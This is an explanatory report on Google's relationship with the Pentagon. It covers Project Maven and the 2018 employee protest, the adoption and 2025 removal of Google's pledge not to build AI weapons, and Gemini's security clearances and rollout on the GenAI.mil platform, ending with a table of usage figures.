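# Google and the Pentagon, from leaving Project Maven in 2018 to supplying GenAI.mil

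## The Project Maven contract and why Google let it lapse

In 2017 Google began supplying artificial intelligence (AI) to the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) under a programme called Project Maven. In June 2018, after its staff protested, it decided not to renew the contract. It then pledged not to build AI for weapons, but dropped that pledge in February 2025. In December 2025 it became the first company with models on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI website for about three million staff. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose.

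### What Maven did and what Google supplied

The Pentagon started Project Maven because American drones were recording far more video than the military's analysts could watch. One sensor system, Gorgon Stare, kept 21 people busy full-time on about 15 percent of its output, according to Breaking Defense's *Google Helps Chinese Military, Why Not US?* (2018). Allen (2017), an early and admiring account of the programme, describes analysts who counted cars and people on a screen and typed the totals into a spreadsheet. Nobody looked at most of the footage. In April 2017, Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, set up a small team to deal with the backlog. His founding memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), said the team's first task was to automate part of the handling of drone video in the campaign against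 the Islamic State (ISIS).

Project Maven used ordinary computer vision. People labelled still images by hand, more than 150,000 by December 2017, and engineers trained neural networks on them. The trained software marked the objects it recognised in new footage and alerted an analyst, who checked the image and judged what it meant. Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran the team, said it was starting with 38 classes of object and hoped to let one analyst do the work of two or three. The Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End* quotes him as saying that AI "will not be selecting a target" any time soon. The first algorithms reached analysts working on missions against ISIS in early December 2017.

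Google was one of several companies on the programme. Its spokesperson told Conger and Cameron, for their article *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, that it was providing programming interfaces for TensorFlow, its free, open-source machine-learning software, for use on unclassified data. The spokesperson said the technology "flags images for human review" and was "for non-offensive uses only." In a later statement carried by Firstpost, Google said any Google Cloud customer could get the same object-recognition software.

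But Google contributed more than free software. The programme's director visited some 50 people working on Maven at Google, according to an internal timeline that the news site The Intercept obtained and described in *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow Exponentially* (2018). The company's engineers kept adjusting the product with the military, including its user interface, and were considering "more challenging use-cases" than detection and limited tracking. In October 2017 a Google team went to Beale Air Force Base to meet the analysts who would begin testing the product in June 2018. Google's part was therefore still in development when the programme's first algorithms went into use.

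Critics did not dispute that a human would review the images, but they objected to what happened after the review. Wakabayashi and Shane (2018) pointed out in *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees* that some drones rely on this kind of analysis to identify people for missile strikes. *Researchers in Support of Google Employees*, an open letter signed by academics and hosted by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, linked the analysis to "signature strikes", in which the military attacks people for patterns in their behaviour rather than for anything it knows they have done. The signatories argued that more accurate image analysis would not make such strikes lawful or fair, and that commanders who came to trust the software would be tempted to cut back the human review.

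The last of those points was a forecast. The link between labelling and strikes was not seriously in dispute. Allen accepted that drone surveillance can help determine whether a person may lawfully be attacked, and Work said the analysis "might end up with us taking a shot." "Non-offensive" fairly described the labelling step but not the wider operation. The public still doesn't know how the military used Google's software in practice or how often it raised false alarms. The Intercept (2019) requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act, but the Pentagon withheld all 5,000 pages it found, saying they contained "critical infrastructure security information."

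### The contract and its value

Google won the work in September 2017, after what Aileen Black, who led its sales to the US government, called a "5-month long race among AI heavyweights." It worked as a subcontractor to ECS Federal, a Virginia company, which kept Google's name out of public view. Black told colleagues in the leaked emails that neither side could issue a press release without the other's consent and that the Pentagon would say nothing about Google without the company's approval. Fei-Fei Li, chief scientist at Google Cloud, warned in the same exchange that the subject was "red meat to the media." The contract ran for 18 months, to March 2019.

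Accounts of the contract's value differ. Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud, told staff that it was worth $9 million. The Washington Times (2018) contrasted that figure with the far larger sums in the emails. Reuters' *Google to not renew contract with the US military for Project Maven* (2018) cites an anonymous source for a figure similar to Greene's.

| Amount | What it covers | Origin | Reported by |
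|---|---|---|---|
| $9 million | Google's contract | Greene, to staff | The Washington Times |
| Under $10 million | Google's share | Anonymous source, on what Google told staff | Reuters |
| $15 million | Google's share over 18 months | Black's email, September 2017 | The Intercept |
| $25–30 million | The whole deal, Google's share included | Black's email | The Intercept |
| $250 million a year | Expected spending as the programme grew | Black's email | The Intercept |
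| $70 million | Maven's initial budget, all contractors | No source named | Reuters |

Nobody has publicly explained the gap between $9 million and $15 million. The $250 million could equally be the yearly revenue Google expected, as The Intercept interpreted it, or the Pentagon's total yearly spending on Maven, because Black wrote only that "spend is budgeted at 250 M per year" as the program grows.

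The contract mattered to Google mainly for what it might lead to. Black described Maven as "directly related" to the Pentagon's move to commercial cloud computing, apparently a reference to the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a contract worth $10 billion over ten years. She also reported that the Pentagon was speeding up Google's security certification, which she called "priceless." Unlike Amazon and Microsoft, Google did not yet sell cloud services that could hold secret data.

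### The protest

Word of the project spread on an internal mailing list in late February 2018, and Conger and Cameron made it public in March. Employees then wrote to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, beginning their letter, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." They asked him to cancel Maven and to "draft, publicize and enforce" a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. Shane and Wakabayashi (2018) reported in *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* that more than 3,100 people, including dozens of senior engineers, had signed by 4 April. The count was close to 4,000 by mid-May, and Reuters put it above 4,600 at the start of June, roughly one in fifteen of Google's 70,000 employees.

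Greene tried to calm employees at a staff meeting in April. Fortune (2018), citing the trade publication Defense One, reported that she promised Google would take on no more work like Maven until it had written ethical principles, and said she was sorry it had signed the contract without them. The principles were slow to appear, and the delay became another grievance.

In May about a dozen employees resigned. They told Gizmodo (2018) that their reasons went beyond drones. Some thought that people, not algorithms, should do work that could end in a killing, or that Google should stay out of military work altogether. Others complained that executives had become less open and less willing to listen, and a few raised unrelated issues, such as Google's sponsorship of a conservative political conference. Gizmodo also noted that because the software was open source, the Pentagon could go on using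 it whether or not Google kept the contract. But dropping the contract would still end Google's part in the work, which was what the employees objected to.

Pressure from outside grew over the same weeks. The academics who wrote in support of the staff asked Google to end the contract, to commit not to develop military technology or let the military use its users' personal data, and to back a ban on autonomous weapons. More than 700 had signed their letter by the start of June and 1,179 by 25 June, among them the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Inside Google, over 700 people had joined a group called Maven Conscientious Objectors, and some employees were planning a public rally at a Google conference in July. The Intercept published the leaked emails on 31 May.

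Greene made her announcement the next day, Friday 1 June, at a weekly meeting of the cloud division. She told staff, "We've always said this was an 18-month contract that we did," and said there would be "no follow-on to Maven," according to people familiar with the meeting cited in Bloomberg's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018).

### What Google decided

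Google kept its existing Maven contract but gave up any further one. In a public post six days later, *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud*, Greene (2018) answered the calls for cancellation by writing that Google Cloud "honors its contracts" and would fulfil its obligations to the customer. The post accompanied Google's new AI Principles, which ruled out AI for weapons. Greene also listed military work that would continue, including cybersecurity, productivity tools and healthcare.

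The staff did not get their first demand and got part of their second, a rule about weapons instead of a ban on all warfare technology. People who spoke to The Intercept on the day of the announcement said Google had not promised to turn down other military contracts involving AI. The company was still pursuing JEDI. Defense One's *Google’s Withdrawal from Pentagon AI Project Risks US Lives, Says Work* (2018) reported that Google representatives had been handing out sales material at a special-operations conference in Florida in May.

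Three people who attended the June meeting told Gizmodo that Greene attributed the decision not to renew to the backlash, which had been bad for the company. According to Engadget's *Google reportedly won’t renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018), she also said Google had pursued the contract at a time when it was actively seeking military work. Google declined to comment. If the three attendees were right, the company left because the protest was hurting it too much, not because it had concluded that labelling drone footage was wrong. Greene's own post is consistent with this, since she still described saving lives as the "overarching intent" of the contract.

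### The case against leaving

The fullest criticism came from Work, who had founded Maven and since left government. At a conference on 26 June 2018 he said that Google's employees had created "an enormous moral hazard" for themselves. In his view, they worried that their software might help to take lives, but other people would bear the risk if they withheld it. The same analysis, he said, might save 500 Americans, 500 allies or 500 civilians from attack. He offered the number as an illustration, not an estimate, and two later speakers doubted that anyone could calculate such a figure. Heather Roff of Cambridge University said that counting lives saved obscured the second- and third-order effects of a technology. Christina Monaco, an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the Pentagon, asked how one would count the lives saved by not acting.

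Work was also alarmed by what the decision implied for other projects. The Pentagon had picked video analysis as the "absolutely least objectionable thing" it could ask of Google, and if the company refused that, it was hard to see what it would accept. He hoped the episode was not "a canary in the coal mine." Josh Marcuse, director of the Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, argued that because AI was dangerous, the military needed companies' help to use it safely.

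Pentagon leaders' most frequent complaint concerned China. Google had recently opened an AI research centre in Beijing, and Work said that under China's policy of "civil-military fusion", its military would use anything that went on there. That November, General Joseph Dunford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the most senior US officer, told a security forum in Halifax that he had "a hard time" with companies that worked hard to enter the Chinese market but did not want to work with the American military (Breaking Defense, 2018). "We are the good guys," he said. In December he called the companies' position "inexplicable", according to *Dunford Discusses Near-Peer Competition, Keeping U.S. Military Edge* (Garamone, 2018).

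Work inferred his claim about the Beijing centre from Chinese policy and did not cite a case of Google research reaching the Chinese military. Even if he was right, his argument is stronger against Google's executives, who chose both to open the centre and to leave Maven, than against employees who objected to any war work. An engineer could consistently oppose both Maven and the Beijing centre, though Work said he had not heard the same employees complain about China.

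### Maven without Google

The programme continued after Google left. By March 2019 The Intercept was linking Maven to Anduril Industries, a defence start-up. The company now most closely tied to it is Palantir, which makes data-analysis software. In May 2024 Palantir won a five-year contract to extend its Maven Smart System to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US forces (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*).

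The system is now used for much more than drone video. A Pentagon official said in September 2026 that more than 100,000 personnel use it (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said that month that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). It now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). A wider licence for the Marine Corps took effect on 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*).

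## The 2018 pledge on weapons and its removal in February 2025

Google published its AI Principles on 7 June 2018, six days after Greene told staff that there would be no follow-on to Maven. *AI at Google: our principles* called them "concrete standards" that would govern the company's research, products and business decisions. Google set itself seven objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias and testing for safety. The weapons pledge came after these, in a separate list of work that Google would refuse.

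### The four exclusions of 2018

Google promised not to design or deploy AI in four areas:

- technologies that cause or are likely to cause "overall harm"; where it saw a material risk, it would go ahead only if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed that risk
- weapons, and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or "directly facilitate" injury
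- technologies that gather or use information for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms"
- technologies with a purpose contrary to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

The pledge's phrase "principal purpose" left room for a tool that helps an army to kill only as a secondary function, and "directly" left room for software several steps away from an attack. "Or implementation" broadened the pledge, since it could cover a harmless product that a customer used mainly to hurt people. Google ruled out only surveillance that violated certain norms, and it did not name them.

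The company also wrote that "we will continue our work with governments and the military in many other areas", and gave cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare and search and rescue as examples. It said it would "actively look for more ways" to help.

The pledge had a mixed reception. Kelleher (2018) called it vague in the headline, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty against fully autonomous weapons, welcomed the pledge and pressed Google to support such a treaty. Castelino (2018), in *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*, reported the campaign's welcome but doubted that the principles were enough to stop Google from taking on another project like Maven.

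### JEDI, the first public application

In October 2018, Google dropped out of the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract, and for the first time publicly cited the principles as a reason to turn down work. The company "couldn't be assured that it would align with our AI Principles", a spokesperson said in a statement carried by Fox Business' *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract*, and parts of the work required government certifications that Google did not hold. Google also disliked the Pentagon's plan to pick a single winner and would have bid for portions of the contract if several companies could have shared it, according to Silicon Republic's *No return to JEDI as Google walks away*.

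JEDI is therefore weak evidence that Google lost a contract because of its principles. Without the certifications, Google would have struggled to win anyway, and it still wanted Pentagon work. *Google Withdraws Plans to Bid for DoD's JEDI Cloud Contract* (Edwards, 2018) reported that Aileen Black, who had won the Maven work, said Google was "heavily pursuing" Pentagon contracts open to more than one cloud provider. Still, Google's first reason for staying out was that it was unsure how the work would fit its principles, even though JEDI was for general computing and not for a weapon.

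### What Google removed in 2025

On 4 February 2025, Google replaced the objectives and the exclusions with three broad tenets: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, announced the change in Google's *Responsible AI*. Most of their post covered other subjects, including an annual report on AI risk and new rules for testing powerful models. They wrote that Google was "updating" its principles but did not mention that it had removed the weapons pledge.

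Reporters found the change by comparing the current page with the old one, which Bloomberg had in screenshots, and seeing that the passage headed "AI applications we will not pursue" was gone (The Boston Globe's *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* carried Bloomberg's report). When the news agency AFP asked about the change, a spokesperson referred it to the Hassabis and Manyika post. Fortune (2025), which ran the AFP story, noted that Sundar Pichai had attended President Trump's inauguration a few weeks earlier, but the timing does not establish Google's motive.

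The revised principles page is more detailed than the post. In it, Google promises to use "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" (quoted in The Star's *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons*, 2025). It also says it will develop and deploy AI where the "likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks". Tech.co pointed out this wording in *Google Goes Back on Promise to Not Use AI in Weapons* and was somewhat suspicious of the word "likely".

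| Subject | June 2018 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Excluded, along with technology mainly meant to injure people | No exclusion |
| Surveillance | Excluded if it violates internationally accepted norms | No exclusion |
| International law and human rights | Excluded if the technology's purpose is contrary to them | Work to stay consistent with them |
| Benefits and risks | Benefits to substantially exceed risks | Much the same |
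| Human control | "Appropriate human direction and control" | "Appropriate human oversight" |
| Custom or general-purpose work | One factor in judging a use | One factor in judging a use |

Google already had the provisions on human oversight, international law and weighing benefits against risks in 2018, though they are often described as the replacement for the old exclusions. In 2025 it mostly removed commitments, and the two categories it removed were the ones the Maven protest had been about.

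### The reasons and the replies

Hassabis and Manyika argued that AI had grown from a niche research subject into a technology that billions of people use. The G7 countries and the International Organization for Standardization had since published frameworks that companies could follow. Countries were also competing for leadership in AI, and the two executives believed that "democracies should lead in AI development." They concluded that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security."

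Hassabis expanded on this about a week later in an interview for Axios, *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025). He said that many organisations now had capable models, including Chinese and open-source developers, and that much of the technology was "commoditized". He argued that Western democratic values were under threat and that Google was "duty bound" to help where it was uniquely able to. That April he gave a more commercial reason to Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, saying that working with governments also allowed Google to work with regulated industries such as banking and health care.

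If capable general-purpose models are widely available, Google denies an army very little by refusing to supply one, but that doesn't explain why it had to drop the weapons exclusion. The special contributions that Hassabis named in both interviews were defences against cyber and biological attacks. Google could have worked on both under the 2018 principles, which listed cybersecurity as permitted military work. A published list of refusals may have made Google a less attractive supplier even for permitted work, but Hassabis did not make that argument.

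Human Rights Watch called the shift "stark". In a statement quoted in Data Center Dynamics' *Google ditches promise not to develop AI weapons*, it warned that armed forces already rely on incomplete or faulty data in their AI tools, which endangers civilians and makes it harder to hold anyone accountable for battlefield decisions. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, objected in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles, Breaking Promise to Limit Military Use* (2025) that Google had replaced its commitments with vague language that would let it take on weapons and surveillance work.

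Alex Turner, a research scientist who left DeepMind in June 2026 over the agreement on classified use, called the argument about democracies a false dichotomy in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026). Turner argued that even if democracies would lose to authoritarian states without autonomous weapons, Google would not have to give the Pentagon everything it demanded, because it could supply some uses and refuse others. Google had done roughly that under its 2018 principles. Turner's argument is weaker if the Pentagon won't accept conditions, but then Google would be dropping them because of the Pentagon's bargaining power, not to defend democracy.

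### Three military projects under both texts

How much the change matters depends on the project. The comparison below is based on the wording, not on rulings by Google.

The 2018 principles left it unclear whether Maven's image labelling was allowed. Google had described the software as "non-offensive", and its immediate purpose was to sort video for analysts. Critics would have answered that labels which help to find people for a missile strike "directly facilitate" injury. Settling the question would have required knowing how the Pentagon used the labels. The surveillance exclusion was also hard to apply, because it referred to norms that Google had not defined.

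Since 2025 Google has not needed to answer either question. It would now weigh the benefits of labelling against the risks, and Robert Work's argument that the same analysis might save 500 lives would count in the project's favour. The old text ruled out any project that fell within the weapons exclusion, however many lives it might save.

Pentagon staff use Google's tools on GenAI.mil to draft documents and plan projects, according to Claw Times. Both versions of the principles permit this office work, but a general-purpose model can help draft a strike order as readily as a training schedule. The words "principal purpose" in the 2018 version would have allowed uses such as drafting strike orders as long as they stayed marginal. The 2025 version also allows them if Google judges the overall benefits large enough.

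The pledge's removal makes the most difference for a drone-swarm controller. In early 2026 the Pentagon was running a contest for "orchestrator" software that would let one person manoeuvre a fleet of air, ground and water vehicles, according to BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms*. The software would turn a commander's spoken commands, such as "left", into digital instructions for the drones. That function alone could serve a search-and-rescue team, a use Google had expressly allowed in 2018. But later stages of the contest called for "target-related awareness and sharing", according to a Bloomberg report reprinted in UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*. Software built to share targets among armed drones would very probably have fallen under the pledge's weapons exclusion.

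The 2025 principles do not rule out in advance a system that directs machines by spoken orders. Google would have to decide whether the human oversight was "appropriate" and whether the benefits were large enough. The company could argue that it had met the first condition because a person gives the orders. But a single word might set dozens of machines moving, and the principles do not specify how closely anyone must supervise each of them.

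### How Google reviews military work now

DeepMind's managers described the review to staff at a meeting in January 2026. Business Insider obtained a recording, and other outlets summarised its report. Employees had asked how partnerships with the Pentagon and the robot maker Boston Dynamics fitted the company's principles, according to Telecomlive's *Google sent ‘clear message’ to employees worried about Pentagon deals*. Tom Lue, DeepMind's vice president of global affairs, answered that Google had a "robust process" for judging such work and reminded them that the company had removed the weapons pledge the year before. He said the "north star" was "whether the benefits substantially exceed the risks", as quoted by Claw Times.

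A senior manager told worried staff that Google was also "leaning more" into national security contracts. Claw Times attributes the phrase to Hassabis, but Telecomlive's *As Google strengthens partnership with Pentagon* attributes it to Lue.

DeepMind has a standing body for such questions, the Responsibility and Safety Council, chaired by two of its executives. The council evaluates research, projects and collaborations, according to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*. Hassabis told Axios in 2025 that he was "very comfortable" with the committees and the people in senior positions. His assurance depended partly on who held those positions, and he has since given up his own. In August 2026 Google announced that he would become DeepMind's chairman and chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

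Not all of his staff shared his confidence. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind in Britain, told Bloomberg that managers had answered employees' concerns by encouraging them to trust the leadership. "But it's all left very broad," she said, as quoted in IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she later resigned over the company's military contracts.

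The drone-swarm contest is the only case in which outsiders have seen anything of the review in practice. *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (Bloomberg, 2026) cites unnamed people briefed on the matter, who said Google's proposal was among the successful ones. On 11 February 2026, a few weeks after submitting it, they said, the company told the government it was withdrawing from the $100 million competition. Bloomberg also saw records showing that the decision followed an internal ethics review.

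Google officially told the government that it withdrew because of a lack of "resourcing", according to the same records. A spokesperson for Google Public Sector, the subsidiary that sells to US government bodies, gave Bloomberg a slightly different explanation, saying the company wanted to "stay focused on the initiatives where our models are most effective". The spokesperson did not address questions about an ethics review. The withdrawal disappointed several employees who had worked on the entry.

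The records make it likely that ethics played a part in Google's refusal, but they do not show that the review alone decided it. If the review did, Google can still refuse a weapons project without a written ban. But it refused only after its staff had submitted a proposal that the old exclusion should have ruled out at the start. Because the company gave other reasons in public, outsiders cannot tell what it objected to or whether it would object again.

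Anthropic, an AI company that has publicly refused to let its models power fully autonomous weapons, also applied to the contest, but the Pentagon did not select it. According to UAS Vision's reprint of the Bloomberg report, Anthropic had concluded that its submission stayed within its own limits. Those limits are narrower than Google's 2018 limits, which also covered weapons under human control.

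Turner accepted that the withdrawal was good news and that Google's ethics review apparently had a real effect, "at least sometimes, on some projects." He objected that such a review works only when Google can see what a project is for. The purpose of a drone contest is clear, but when a customer may use a general-purpose model for any lawful purpose, as the Pentagon may under the 2026 agreement on classified work, Google does not learn how the model is used and so has little to assess. In 2018, Google had treated much the same uncertainty as a reason to stay out of JEDI.

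### Whether the principles changed

In April 2025, less than three months after announcing the revision, Hassabis told Perrigo that "nothing's changed about our principles". He said the fundamental thing had always been to weigh the benefits, which must substantially outweigh the risk of harm, and that respect for international law and human rights was "all still in there".

He is right that Google kept its 2018 test of benefits against risks and its commitment to international law, but wrong that nothing changed. Google introduced the exclusions in 2018 with the words "in addition to the above objectives", so a project could pass the general test and still be off limits. Since February 2025, a weapon that passes the test is no longer off limits. Hassabis's earlier remark to Axios, that "our values and our intent has not changed", is harder to check because it concerns what Google's leaders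 want rather than what they have published.

Turner argues in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that Google plainly contradicted itself by removing the prohibitions and then declaring the principles unchanged. In the longer essay, he adds that a real principle binds its holder in advance, so it can't be set aside later by weighing the benefits. Google might reply, correctly, that in 2018 it reserved the right to adapt its approach, and that words like "principal" and "directly" always left it plenty of discretion. Still, employees and outsiders could hold the company to those words, which is much harder to do when Google decides for itself how to balance benefits and harms.

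Hassabis had earlier accepted stricter limits than the AI Principles. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, he insisted on a clause barring military use of the lab's technology. The protection "quietly disappeared" after several corporate restructurings, according to TIME. In 2018 he and DeepMind also signed the Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge, a public promise to "neither participate in nor support" the development, manufacture, trade or use of weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Jeff Dean, who later became Google's chief scientist, signed too.

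That pledge is narrower than the exclusion Google dropped, since it does not cover weapons under human control. The 2025 revision did not cancel the pledge, and Hassabis told Axios that he still opposed autonomous weapons, though "some countries are building them". Turner thinks the revision and the classified agreement both appear to break the pledge. A signatory could answer that selling a general-purpose model is not the same as supporting autonomous weapons. Turner wants signatories still at Google to make that case openly, admit they no longer hold to the pledge, or quit.

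## How Google's cloud and Gemini were cleared for the Pentagon and reached GenAI.mil

Google said it dropped out of JEDI in 2018 partly because it lacked some of the required government certifications. Before Pentagon staff can use a cloud company's products, the company needs a security authorisation to hold the military's data and a contract through which the Pentagon can place orders. Google obtained much of both while its weapons pledge was still in force.

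### Security authorisations

The Pentagon gives each cloud service an Impact Level (IL), which sets how sensitive its data may be. IL5 is the highest level for sensitive unclassified data (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*), which the government calls controlled unclassified information. A squadron's maintenance schedule might qualify, since it isn't secret but the Pentagon wouldn't publish it. IL6 covers data classified up to Secret, such as the plan for a coming operation. The Pentagon's cloud security guide stops at IL6, but officials use "IL7" for Top Secret systems, which might hold a report that would expose an intelligence source.

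The Pentagon keeps Secret data on a separate network, SIPR, and Top Secret data on another, JWICS, so a company can't simply enable an IL5 product for classified work.

Google set up a subsidiary, Google Public Sector, in 2022. The company obtained IL5 authorisation to handle unclassified work on its commercial cloud. Google Cloud (2025) describes the Pentagon's part of that cloud as "software-defined", meaning that the company relies more on software controls than on separate buildings to keep military data apart. The cloud also has FedRAMP High authorisation, the strictest grade in the security review for civilian agencies.

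For classified work, Google offers a different product, Google Distributed Cloud, a package of servers and software that a customer can install in its own building. One version is "air-gapped", meaning it never connects to the internet or to Google's public cloud. In April 2024 Google announced that this version could host Secret and Top Secret work for US intelligence agencies and Top Secret work for the Pentagon. It received IL6 authorisation in 2025, the same year Google made Gemini available on the system.

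On a connected cloud, a user's request travels to a Google data centre, where Google's computers run the model and can log the exchange. In an air-gapped installation, which the Pentagon wants in order to keep out spies, the model runs on machines inside the customer's perimeter, and the request, the answer and any log stay there. Staff with security clearances bring in the updates. Google can't monitor the traffic from outside or cut off a user whose requests look dangerous, and it learns only what the customer, or any cleared Google engineers on site, may pass on.

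In June 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, defended separate facilities, saying secret work needed a cloud that was "way more defended" and "only usable by us", according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026).

Josh Marcuse, director of defence strategy at Google Public Sector and a former director of the Defense Innovation Board, disagrees. In *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security’s AI Era* (2026), an essay for the Washington think tank CNAS, he urged the Pentagon to move away from government-only data centres and find secure ways to use commercial ones. He argued that demand for AI in defence would far exceed anything the government could build for itself. Google would profit from such a change, but the shortage he describes also worries the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley. Harper (2026)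 reported in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward* that Stanley said in September, "we don't have the capacity".

### The contracts and what they are worth

The Pentagon cancelled JEDI in 2021. In December 2022 it awarded a replacement, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), to Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle together, the kind of shared contract Google had asked for in 2018. The four companies compete for individual orders, worth up to $9 billion in total.

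In summer 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) gave contracts for advanced AI to Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Each was worth "up to $200 million", according to DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* (2025). Google received its contract in July. In November 2026 the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office, in line with President Trump's order on federal terminology, according to Soldier Systems' *Department of War Redesignates CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

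Both sums are limits on what the Pentagon may order, and it does not have to spend that much. When OpenAI received its $200 million contract in June 2025, the Pentagon committed just under $2 million at signing, according to its notice.

In August 2025, the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the whole federal government, gave agencies another way to buy Gemini. It offered Gemini for Government, a package of Gemini models, search and agent tools, for 47 cents per agency. OpenAI and Anthropic had each offered their products for a dollar that month. The companies were evidently competing for users, since those prices could not cover the cost of running a model.

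When Google and the Pentagon announced GenAI.mil, they did not give a price or name the contract behind it. It is plausible that the work came under the CDAO award. The public record does not show how much Google has earned from the platform.

### The launch of GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil opened on 9 December 2025 with Gemini for Government as its only product. Marcuse writes that the launch came 54 days after the order. Staff saw a pop-up message on their computers with the line "I want YOU to use AI", and some suspected a hack. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, then emailed everyone to confirm that the site was real. He expected every member of the department to "log in, learn it" and start using it immediately, according to *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool* (Lopez, 2025).

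The site is open to military personnel, civilian employees and contractors, about three million people. They need a connection to the unclassified network and a common access card, the Pentagon's standard identity card. They may enter controlled unclassified information, and a green banner at the top of the page reminds them of the limits. The Pentagon prohibits them from uploading personal data.

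Google's examples of suitable work are mostly clerical, such as summarising policy handbooks, making compliance checklists, pulling key terms out of contract documents and speeding up hiring. One example, "detailed risk assessments for operational planning", is closer to military operations. Lopez also asked the tool how it would help the department, and its list included analysing satellite images. A chatbot's description of its own abilities is poor evidence of how people use it, but the answer shows how easily one general-purpose model could serve as both an office assistant and an image-analysis tool.

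Google promises never to use the Pentagon's data on the platform to train its "public models". That addresses the risk that a sensitive document might resurface in an ordinary user's Gemini answers, but not how long the company or the Pentagon keeps prompts, or who can read them. Several service members raised those questions with DefenseScoop in the first week.

On 10 March 2026, the Pentagon added Agent Designer to GenAI.mil, the trade publication MeriTalk reported. The tool lets staff build custom assistants without writing code. Users give an assistant standing instructions for a particular job and can then reuse it. In June, the Pentagon moved GAMECHANGER, a search tool for more than 50,000 defence policy documents, onto the platform, according to the CDAO (2026).

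Officials cite the number of agents staff have built as evidence of success, though this doesn't measure how many were used more than once. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026) reports that Jacob Glassman, a senior research official, said in April that staff had built 100,000. By June the CDAO claimed "hundreds of thousands", but Marcuse still used the lower figure in August.

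### An unclassified task, step by step

An infantry corporal told DefenseScoop how he used Gemini to write standard operating procedures, a unit's instructions for routine jobs. He first wrote an outline, then prompted the model for specific content and told it "exactly what I'm wanting it to achieve."

With a technique called retrieval-augmented generation, the software can search a collection of documents for passages relevant to a request. The model then drafts its answer from those passages and the prompt. Google reportedly places citation markers beside the retrieved material so that readers can check it.

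The corporal said it was crucial to proofread and fact-check everything the model produced. He was pleased with the result, which covered points he had not considered, and said he had received "a lot of kudos" for the work.

The choice of documents is a weak point in this process. Earlier Pentagon tools searched collections that a unit had assembled itself. A defence official told DefenseScoop that Google's version drew by default on stored web pages, which the official called "catastrophic for accuracy" in work that needs verifiable sources. Users could turn the setting off, but nobody had trained them to look for it. The War Department (2025) had presented the web connection as an advantage, saying that grounding answers in Google Search "dramatically reduces" the risk of invented facts. Both could be right, because a model that draws on web pages may invent less but repeat the mistakes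 on those pages. Neither the Pentagon nor the official cited any test results.

### How many people use it

Pentagon officials have given a new usage total for GenAI.mil every few weeks, and they do not always count the same thing. An early figure appeared in the War Department's announcement of its OpenAI deal, *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. The May figure comes from a Pentagon announcement summarised in *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*, an article from SOAA, a special-operations association. Kelley (2026) reported the July figure in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, and the War Department gave another in its August release on Grok. The highest figure appeared in Graham (2026), *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*.

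| Date | Figure | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | About 80,000 | Users of earlier generative AI tools | Harper |
| February 2026 | Over 1 million | Unique users since launch | War Department |
| 23 April | Over 1.2 million | "Discrete users" | DefenseScoop |
| 1 May | 1.3 million | Personnel using the platform | SOAA |
| 12 June | 1.5 million | Described as using AI "every day" | DefenseScoop |
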